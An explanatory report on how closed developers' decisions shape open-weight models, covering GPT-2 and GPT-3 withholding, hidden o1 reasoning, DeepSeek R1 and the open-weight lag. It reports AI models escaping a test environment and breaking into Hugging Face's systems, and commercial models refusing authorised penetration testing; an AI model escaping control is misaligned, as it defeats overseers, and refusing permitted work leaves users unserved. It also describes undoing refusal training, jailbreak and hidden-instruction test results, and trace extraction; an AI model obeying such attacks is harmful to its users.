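# How the choices of Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier AI developers affect open-weight models

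## Open and closed models, and how one affects the other

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by putting its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the output is close to what the developer wants. The weights store the information the model learned in training and determine how it behaves, so anyone with a copy of them, a short program to do the calculations and enough hardware can run the model themselves.

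Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. Both keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders use these closed models through an app or an API, which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. Other developers, most of them currently Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The two groups compete for the same users, read the same papers and sometimes train their models on each other's outputs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about their closed models can therefore affect what open-weight models can do, who uses them and what the law allows, though the size of the effect is disputed.

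Open-weight is a weaker claim than open source. Programmers who release open-source software publish the code that people wrote, so others can read it, correct it and rebuild the program. Weights are more like the finished program. Others can run them, but can't tell from them which data the developer used or how the training went. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which keeps the usual definition of open source, extended it to AI and included training data and code. Meta, which calls its Llama models open source, rejected the definition. TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported at the time that the models did not meet it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*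 reported that none of them came with the data recipe that the definition calls for.

Licences can add conditions too. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. But according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products have to display the model's name.

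### What changes once the weights are out

The developer of a model sold through an API can raise the price, retire the model, refuse a subject or close a customer's account. Someone with the weights can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, keep the same version for years, and fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour or skills). Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but they choose which models customers can fine-tune and what data they accept. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), from a British law firm, gives examples from professional practice: privileged documents that may not leave the building, research that others must be able to repeat, and authorised attempts to break into computer systems to test their security, which commercial models regularly refuse to help with even when the tester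 has written permission.

Most users can't run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is far more than a home computer can handle, so most users go through a hosting company, though a government or a well-funded criminal group can run such models on its own hardware. Users can still choose their host, and hosts compete on price. In July 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged $0.28 per million tokens (fragments of words) for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

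That last possibility is the main worry about release, because much of what protects a closed model from misuse sits outside the model. Requests pass through the developer's servers, where filters can block them and staff can look for suspicious patterns across thousands of accounts and ban the worst ones. A fix for a newly found trick reaches every user the same day. None of this works on a copy that runs elsewhere, because the developer can't see the requests or recall the copy. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, on "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

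A model's refusal training is released along with its weights, but users can undo it. To teach a model to refuse, a developer trains it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, which changes the weights so that it is likely to refuse. The model mostly keeps the knowledge needed to answer. A user with the weights can train it the same way on dangerous requests paired with helpful answers, using a tiny fraction of the data and computing power that went into the model. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI (2026) added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

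A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous skill out. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, but the model kept most of the skill. According to company figures reported by Metro Libre, the released model solved 81% of the problems on an internal cybersecurity test, and the unrestricted version solved 90.5%.

### Distillation and marginal risk

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. For example, a small company that wants its model to repair faulty code might send 100,000 faulty programs to a stronger model through the API, save each repaired version with its explanation, and train its own model to produce the same repairs. The company pays only for the requests and never has access to the stronger model's weights, but its own model gains some of the stronger model's skill. *Adversarial Distillation*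 (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that urges action against Chinese firms over the practice, describes less obvious uses, in which the stronger model can also write the practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts during training.

Distillation is often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. It is unauthorised when it breaks the terms or access rules of the stronger model's developer, for instance by using accounts under false names. Anthropic calls this a "distillation attack".

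Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Releasing a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds almost no risk if a dozen downloadable models already do so, but releasing one that finds unknown flaws in widely used software might add a great deal if nothing else that people can run unsupervised is nearly as capable. The same model can therefore be dangerous to release at first but add little risk months later, once comparable models are available.

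People disagree mostly about whether the baseline for measuring a release's added risk should include closed models, whose safeguards attackers sometimes bypass. Each release also raises the baseline for the next one, so a string of releases can look harmless one by one while the total risk climbs. The added risk also depends on the field. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, relays the argument that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves far higher practical barriers than attacking software, so good instructions alone add less risk.

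Releasing an open-weight model can also lower risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When closed models refused to help with its defence, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight GLM model. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, concludes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts his view with that of a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because attackers change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

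### Five routes from a closed developer to open models

The simplest way a frontier developer can affect open models is by withholding its own. While a model stays private, nobody outside the company can distil it or study how it behaves, so the makers of open models have to reach the same ability through their own research. This gives governments and defenders more time, but it also leaves a gap in the market that an open-weight model may fill.

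Once a developer sells access to a model, others can train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. How much they gain is very hard to measure. CNAS considers the evidence strong enough to act on, but concedes that a clean measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the focus on distillation overlooks training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic marking. He writes in his newsletter Interconnects that the leading American developers pay very large sums for new environments, and that the followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

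Granting or cutting access to closed models is a separate route of influence, because it affects users as well as rival developers. When a company denies people access, they have a reason to prefer a model that nobody can take from them. The Hindustan Times article reported that Washington's unpredictable handling of access to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol was pushing users towards Chinese open-weight models. Price is a good alternative explanation, since the same article put the average cost of a test task at $2.75 for Fable, $0.95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable system.

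Closed developers also publish tests and methods. A paper on a training method saves other developers from repeating failed experiments, and a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) gives everyone the same target to train towards. Makers of open models can adopt published safety techniques for free.

Frontier developers also affect open models through lobbying. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, Anthropic called in July 2026 for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. OpenAI signed an industry letter against restrictions on open models a day after it was published, and Anthropic was not among the first signatories, according to @IT.

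One decision can affect open-weight models in several of these ways, and the effects can oppose each other. For example, if a developer closes its accounts in China, distillation there becomes harder, but open-weight models become more attractive.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The researcher Sebastian Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026. Moonshot had released its weights a month earlier, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its main rivals come from three other Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. There are few American models of comparable size, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron.

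The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The research institute Epoch AI computes it from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and Epoch averages the daily lags. The average lag was about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and four months, or 8 points on the index, for January to late May 2026.

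The measured lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so by score alone closed models had been ahead for at least five months. But both scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled test results and treats the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the runs, which is a lenient rule. If the condition is a strictly higher score, the average lag for 2026 grows from four months to six.

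Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, had no newer general estimate by the end of October 2026, but Raschka's tracker is more recent. For each open-weight model, he measures the time between the release of its weights and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed index. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with most other major open releases two to six months behind.

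These figures do not show that the gap has halved since May, because Epoch's daily average includes the time between open-weight releases and Raschka's figure leaves it out. An open-weight model compares best with closed models on the day it is released. By 3 December no stronger open-weight model had appeared, so the same score was 93 days behind, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 led by 368 points to 337. The choice of measure can matter even more. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, whereas Epoch calculated that year that it had taken 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

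Epoch thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed developers also don't release everything they have. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, with the caveat that faulty outside hosting may lower open models' scores on private tests. Using its own tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released six months earlier.

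The lag also differs by skill. In September 2026, Epoch estimated a lag of about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning, which it tested with photos of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks. Lambert expects open models to stay closest in coding, where models can learn from a lot of public code and a computer can check the answers.

Moonshot's own results for K3.1 Pro, which IT之家 published, only partly support his claim. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, the model scored 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. On Program Bench, a coding test, it scored 31.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 65.0. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, it came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

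### What a decision can be blamed or credited for

Because the lag is so uncertain, it is hard to tell how any single decision affected it. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is one example. Less than a week after Moonshot released it in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies, according to @IT. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought distillation from Claude clearly explained part of K3's gains, but nowhere near all of them. K3 was the largest open model up to then, which accounts for many of its gains, and its preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. That suggests Moonshot would have reached much the same level without Claude, although the earlier models on that line may also have been distilled from American ones.

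For each decision since 2019, we can try to find out what the developer decided and what reason it gave, what the makers of open models did next, and what anyone measured about capability or harm. It is harder to work out what would probably have happened without that decision.

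## OpenAI withholds GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI was among the first developers to withhold a language model for fear of misuse. Anyone can now download far stronger models than GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the case is still useful because enough time has passed to see how long people took to copy the models and why they did it.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, on 14 February 2019. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), getting a good passage took a few tries, and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

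OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce fake social media posts, spam and phishing emails. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish.

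### The staged release of GPT-2

The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million weights. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May 2019 and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). Between releases, OpenAI watched how people used the smaller versions and gave a few outside research groups early access to the larger ones.

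Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, an early example of reasoning about marginal risk. But a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

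OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. A detector that mislabels one human-written post in twenty would wrongly flag 50,000 in every million. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that by November OpenAI had found some talk of misusing GPT-2 and a small number of explicit plans, but no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. OpenAI had monitored websites and forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Most of the people discussing misuse had little technical skill, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the GPT-2 announcement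 had set off the discussion.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A government or a skilled criminal group would not discuss its plans on a public forum, as the report concedes. The monitoring also took place before OpenAI released the full model, so it mostly shows what people did with the smaller versions.

### GPT-3 stays behind an API

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI began offering it to selected customers through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights:

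- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large that few organisations besides big companies could run them, so an API would bring them to more small businesses.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse through an API, whereas it could not change who had access to weights it had already released.

Customers needed OpenAI's approval before their products went live. Reviewers asked who would use a product and how freely those users could generate text. OpenAI promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

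OpenAI had presented withholding GPT-2 as a temporary experiment, but it gave no date for releasing GPT-3's weights. Evidence about misuse could have settled the safety question in time, but OpenAI would still have had a commercial reason to withhold the weights, because releasing them for free would have let other companies sell the same model. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in a deal VentureBeat described as exclusive. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of another general-purpose language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

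OpenAI (2024) later defended the API by noting that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. The argument is sound, but the models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so the example does not show how much harm the API prevented in GPT-3's first years.

### How long the copies took

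The delays below run from February 2019 for GPT-2 and from June 2020 for GPT-3.

| Model | Weights released | Delay | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | August 2019 | 6 months | Same size as the full GPT-2, similar results on most test texts |
| GPT-Neo, up to 2.7 billion | March 2021 | 9 months | Under 2% of the full GPT-3's size |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | June 2021 | 12 months | Similar results to a smaller GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights |
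| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | February 2022 | 20 months | About a ninth of the full GPT-3's size |
| OPT, up to 175 billion | May 2022 | 23 months | Same size, and comparable results by Meta's account |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | July 2022 | 25 months | Same size, but a multilingual model with different training data |

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built OpenGPT-2 with their supervisors. The students had never worked on language models. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model made by other researchers, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Their write-up, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the price of the computing at about $50,000. Their model predicted most test texts about as well as OpenAI's did, and they released it more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

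Others had finished before them. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had trained a full-size copy on computers that Google lent him for free. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had spent €600 to €800 himself and planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. After talking to researchers, he decided not to publish them. He had also found that his copy performed "significantly worse" than the original, although the two were nearly identical in design, as he reported in an *Addendum*.

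GPT-3 took much longer to match because it was much larger. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who organised on the chat service Discord, made GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, the group had code by mid-2021 that could train a model of GPT-3's full size, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed it. The group had kept the GPT-Neo models for several months before releasing them, because its members saw them as practice and didn't expect anyone to care.

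Meta let anyone download the smaller versions of OPT, but researchers had to apply for the largest. BigScience, an international research project coordinated by Hugging Face, released BLOOM for anyone to download. BLOOM covered dozens of languages, so it was more an alternative to GPT-3 than a copy of it.

Claims that any of these models matched GPT-3 depend on how the testers marked the answers. EleutherAI marked the same multiple-choice test by the letter of the correct answer and by its full text, and using the full text raised results about as much as going from 6.7 billion weights to 175 billion. The two-year delay also understates how far behind open models were, because by 2022 the original GPT-3 was no longer OpenAI's best model. OpenAI had developed InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. That spring, an EleutherAI member founded another group, CarperAI, because he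 saw nobody trying to build an open equivalent.

### Did withholding buy time?

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2 so that it could check for bias and plan for misuse, and so that the public could get used to large language models. The delay gave OpenAI about six months before someone else published an equivalent model. The last months of the delay achieved even less, because other developers had released larger models by November 2019. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

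Researchers used the delay to study bias, persuasion and detection, but they didn't produce a reliable defence, and OpenAI didn't show that the delay had prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could equally mean that the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to anyone. OpenAI's own findings favour the second explanation, since it concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

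The Brown students argued that delaying release was pointless when so many people could replicate the model. They also argued that release would help defenders, because language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that release had some defensive value, but replied that it also enables misuse directly and that attackers can evade detectors.

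Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, has since become more cautious about acting on predicted harms. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes him calling it "a big problem" when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy. Clark was writing about regulation, but the objection also applies to withholding GPT-2. He still supports the announcement's advice that governments monitor AI's effects more systematically.

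There is better evidence that OpenAI influenced how others released their models, at least for a while. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover. Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and the Israeli company AI21 limited a release to the size that was already public. Leahy's change of mind is the clearest case, because he had a finished model and a release date. However, most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and all of it dates from 2019.

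Staged release was harder to keep up later. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI had already moved from staged release to permanent API access. Staged access returned in 2026 for models with strong hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

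### Did it prompt the open replications?

Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black founded EleutherAI in July 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI opened the API. Leahy still had the free computing from his GPT-2 project. The group said on its early home page that it aimed to replicate "a GPT-3 sized model" and give it to the public for free. Because OpenAI had not released its training data either, the volunteers assembled their own, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, which other developers could use.

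EleutherAI's members gave several motives in their own accounts. The group's history of its first year describes bored enthusiasts in a pandemic who did not expect to get very far. One contributor, Shivanshu Purohit, recalls being among "the salty people" who were still waiting for access to the API. The group also argued for releasing weights on safety grounds, which OpenAI had cited a year earlier for withholding them. It said that companies have an incentive to play down the risks of their own products, so outside researchers need models they can examine.

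The group's later choices support the view that lack of access was a main motive. GPT-NeoX was the largest language model anyone could freely download when EleutherAI released it in February 2022. By the end of the year it was tied for sixth largest. EleutherAI stopped trying to build the largest open model and turned to studying how models work. Its members wrote that researchers no longer depended on them for access. But the group had also lost several leaders to paid jobs, some of them at OpenAI, and was struggling to organise unpaid work. Leahy left to start Conjecture, a company that studies AI safety and aims not to publish dangerous findings.

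Withholding GPT-3 probably created EleutherAI, or at least gave it its purpose. Its link to the larger open models is weaker. Meta complained that API users could not study a model's weights, but it had released a 13-billion-weight model before GPT-NeoX and had the money and staff to release larger ones whatever OpenAI did. If OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020, others would have had a model of that size about two years earlier, but they would have had less reason to learn how to build one, and the Pile might never have existed.

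### What replication costs now

Copying these models has become very cheap. In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, showed how to train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The full model has 12 times as many weights. If the cost rose in proportion, training it on the same amount of text would cost roughly $250, compared with the Brown students' $50,000. Karpathy also estimated that a GPT-3 version with 350 million weights would cost more, about $2,000, mainly because OpenAI had trained the GPT-3 models on 30 times as much text as he used.

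The strongest models, by contrast, have become more expensive. In 2024 OpenAI said the most capable models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so two students with a cloud computing grant could not copy one. A developer that withholds its best model today can therefore expect to keep amateurs from reproducing it for years, but large companies and governments can still pay to build their own.

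## OpenAI hides o1's reasoning and DeepSeek publishes R1's, 2024 to 2025

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt and the older GPT-4o solved 12%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Users saw the answer and a model-written summary of the steps, but could not read the steps themselves. OpenAI had withheld the weights of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and with o1 it also withheld part of the output.

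OpenAI hides o1's reasoning trace. In a trace for a geometry problem, the model might try one approach, get a negative length, notice the mistake and start again. Training another model on whole traces teaches it to produce such steps, including the checks and corrections that people usually leave out of written solutions, while training it only on final answers teaches it little about how to find them. Good traces are expensive to make because someone first has to build a model that can reason. A rival who can read the traces can train on them and avoid most of that expense. According to CNAS, many American developers hide their traces because of this risk.

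OpenAI explained its safety reason for hiding o1's reasoning in much more detail than its commercial one. It wanted to monitor the reasoning traces for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating the user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to follow its content rules in the traces, and it did not want users to see the uncensored traces. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" as factors, without saying how much each factor counted.

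The safety reason would hold even if nobody distilled models. But it is a weaker explanation for why programmers who use the API could not choose to see the traces, especially since OpenAI charged for them. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

OpenAI's announcement still included o1-preview's reasoning traces for several difficult problems. OpenAI also disclosed that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more time to think. Competitors therefore knew roughly what kind of training to try and that it worked.

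### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Anyone could download the weights and read the model's reasoning traces. R1's MIT License let people use it commercially, modify it and train other models on its outputs.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they first made an experimental model, R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but not to hold a conversation, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, without showing it how to solve them. A program compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran its code against test cases.

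For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, with a separate reward for laying out the response properly. The training method then compared each attempt with the other 15:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for one attempt, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and we ignore the layout reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. $A_i$ is then about +1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

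The base model matters a lot. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that training can make the right answer a model's likeliest guess if it is already among the likelier ones. The method failed when Guo and colleagues first tried it on two much smaller models, which wrote longer answers but repeated themselves.

The method worked well on V3-Base. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning traces grew much longer, and late in training it began to write "wait" far more often as it reconsidered a step. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English.

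To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's traces and then ran reinforcement learning. People and another DeepSeek model had rewritten the traces to be more readable. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only correct ones, and added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then fine-tuned the original base model on all 800,000 samples and ran another round of reinforcement learning.

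R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. It was slightly behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and far behind on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it was hard to use o1's API from mainland China. DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, excluding the cost of training the base model.

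### What other models learned from visible traces

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of these models solved in DeepSeek's tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

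| Model | Training in reasoning | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not a reasoning model | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1's samples | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1's samples | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1's samples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
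| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1's samples | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | Both | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The two 32B models are the most useful comparison because both started from the same Qwen model. The one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning solved 47% of the AIME problems, while the one trained only to imitate R1's samples solved 72.6%. A developer with a small model gained more from a stronger model's traces than from a long and expensive training run of its own.

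The smallest model beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in competition mathematics but did much worse than GPT-4o on science and programming. It had learned a way of working through exam problems but lacked a larger model's knowledge.

In the s1 study (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 reasoning traces to train a model that outscored o1-preview on the AIME. They chose the questions for difficulty, variety and quality, and collected the traces from a version of Google's Gemini that showed its reasoning. Fine-tuning their base model, a 32B Qwen, on these traces took less than half an hour on 16 processors. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much new mathematics, so the traces probably brought out abilities that Qwen already had.

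Google soon stopped showing Gemini's raw reasoning traces. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the likely reason was fear of distillation, and that prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini. Attempts to extract the traces continued after Google hid them, and CNAS reports that Google has since documented a single campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts.

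### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI?

After R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. According to Lambert, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had manipulated the API to extract o1's hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI said it had seen evidence of distillation but did not publish account records, prompts or samples that outsiders could check.

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In documents released with the paper, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that R1's success had not depended on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore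 have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, though DeepSeek denied adding such text on purpose.

Those web pages probably can't explain R1's reasoning ability. DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so any OpenAI text in the data came from earlier models that were much worse at hard mathematics. R1-Zero also reached 77.9% on the AIME without being fine-tuned on any examples of reasoning.

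Guo and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have collected traces from o1. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. That supports the claim that a model can learn to reason without traces from o1. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, so the test can't rule out that R1 had other help.

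In a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that disguised where the requests came from. CNAS quotes OpenAI's description of Chinese distillation as a "maturing ecosystem" whose methods changed as OpenAI added protections. These claims are more specific than the 2025 accusation, but they do not establish what went into R1.

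On the public evidence, R1's reasoning came mainly from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published the method in enough detail for others to use it, while OpenAI has not published evidence for its claim that DeepSeek trained on output from OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek has not released the base model's training data, so nobody outside the company can check how much of it came from those models.

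### CAISI tests DeepSeek's models

On 30 September 2025, the US government's CAISI published an evaluation of the capability and safety of DeepSeek's open-weight models. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

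NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's model for similar results.

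CAISI also gave the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a separate test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material the models handled while doing tasks for a user. R1-0528 was on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow these instructions. In simulations, hijacked models sent phishing emails and ran malware.

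CAISI had political reasons to find fault with DeepSeek. Its tasks include securing American leadership in AI, and in the same release the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek's own tests led to a similar result. When prompts included jailbreaks, 85.9% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 12.1% for o1 and 26.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When DeepSeek added the filter it uses on its own service, R1's share of unsafe responses fell to 4.3%. The filter flags conversations that contain suspicious keywords and has another model review them.

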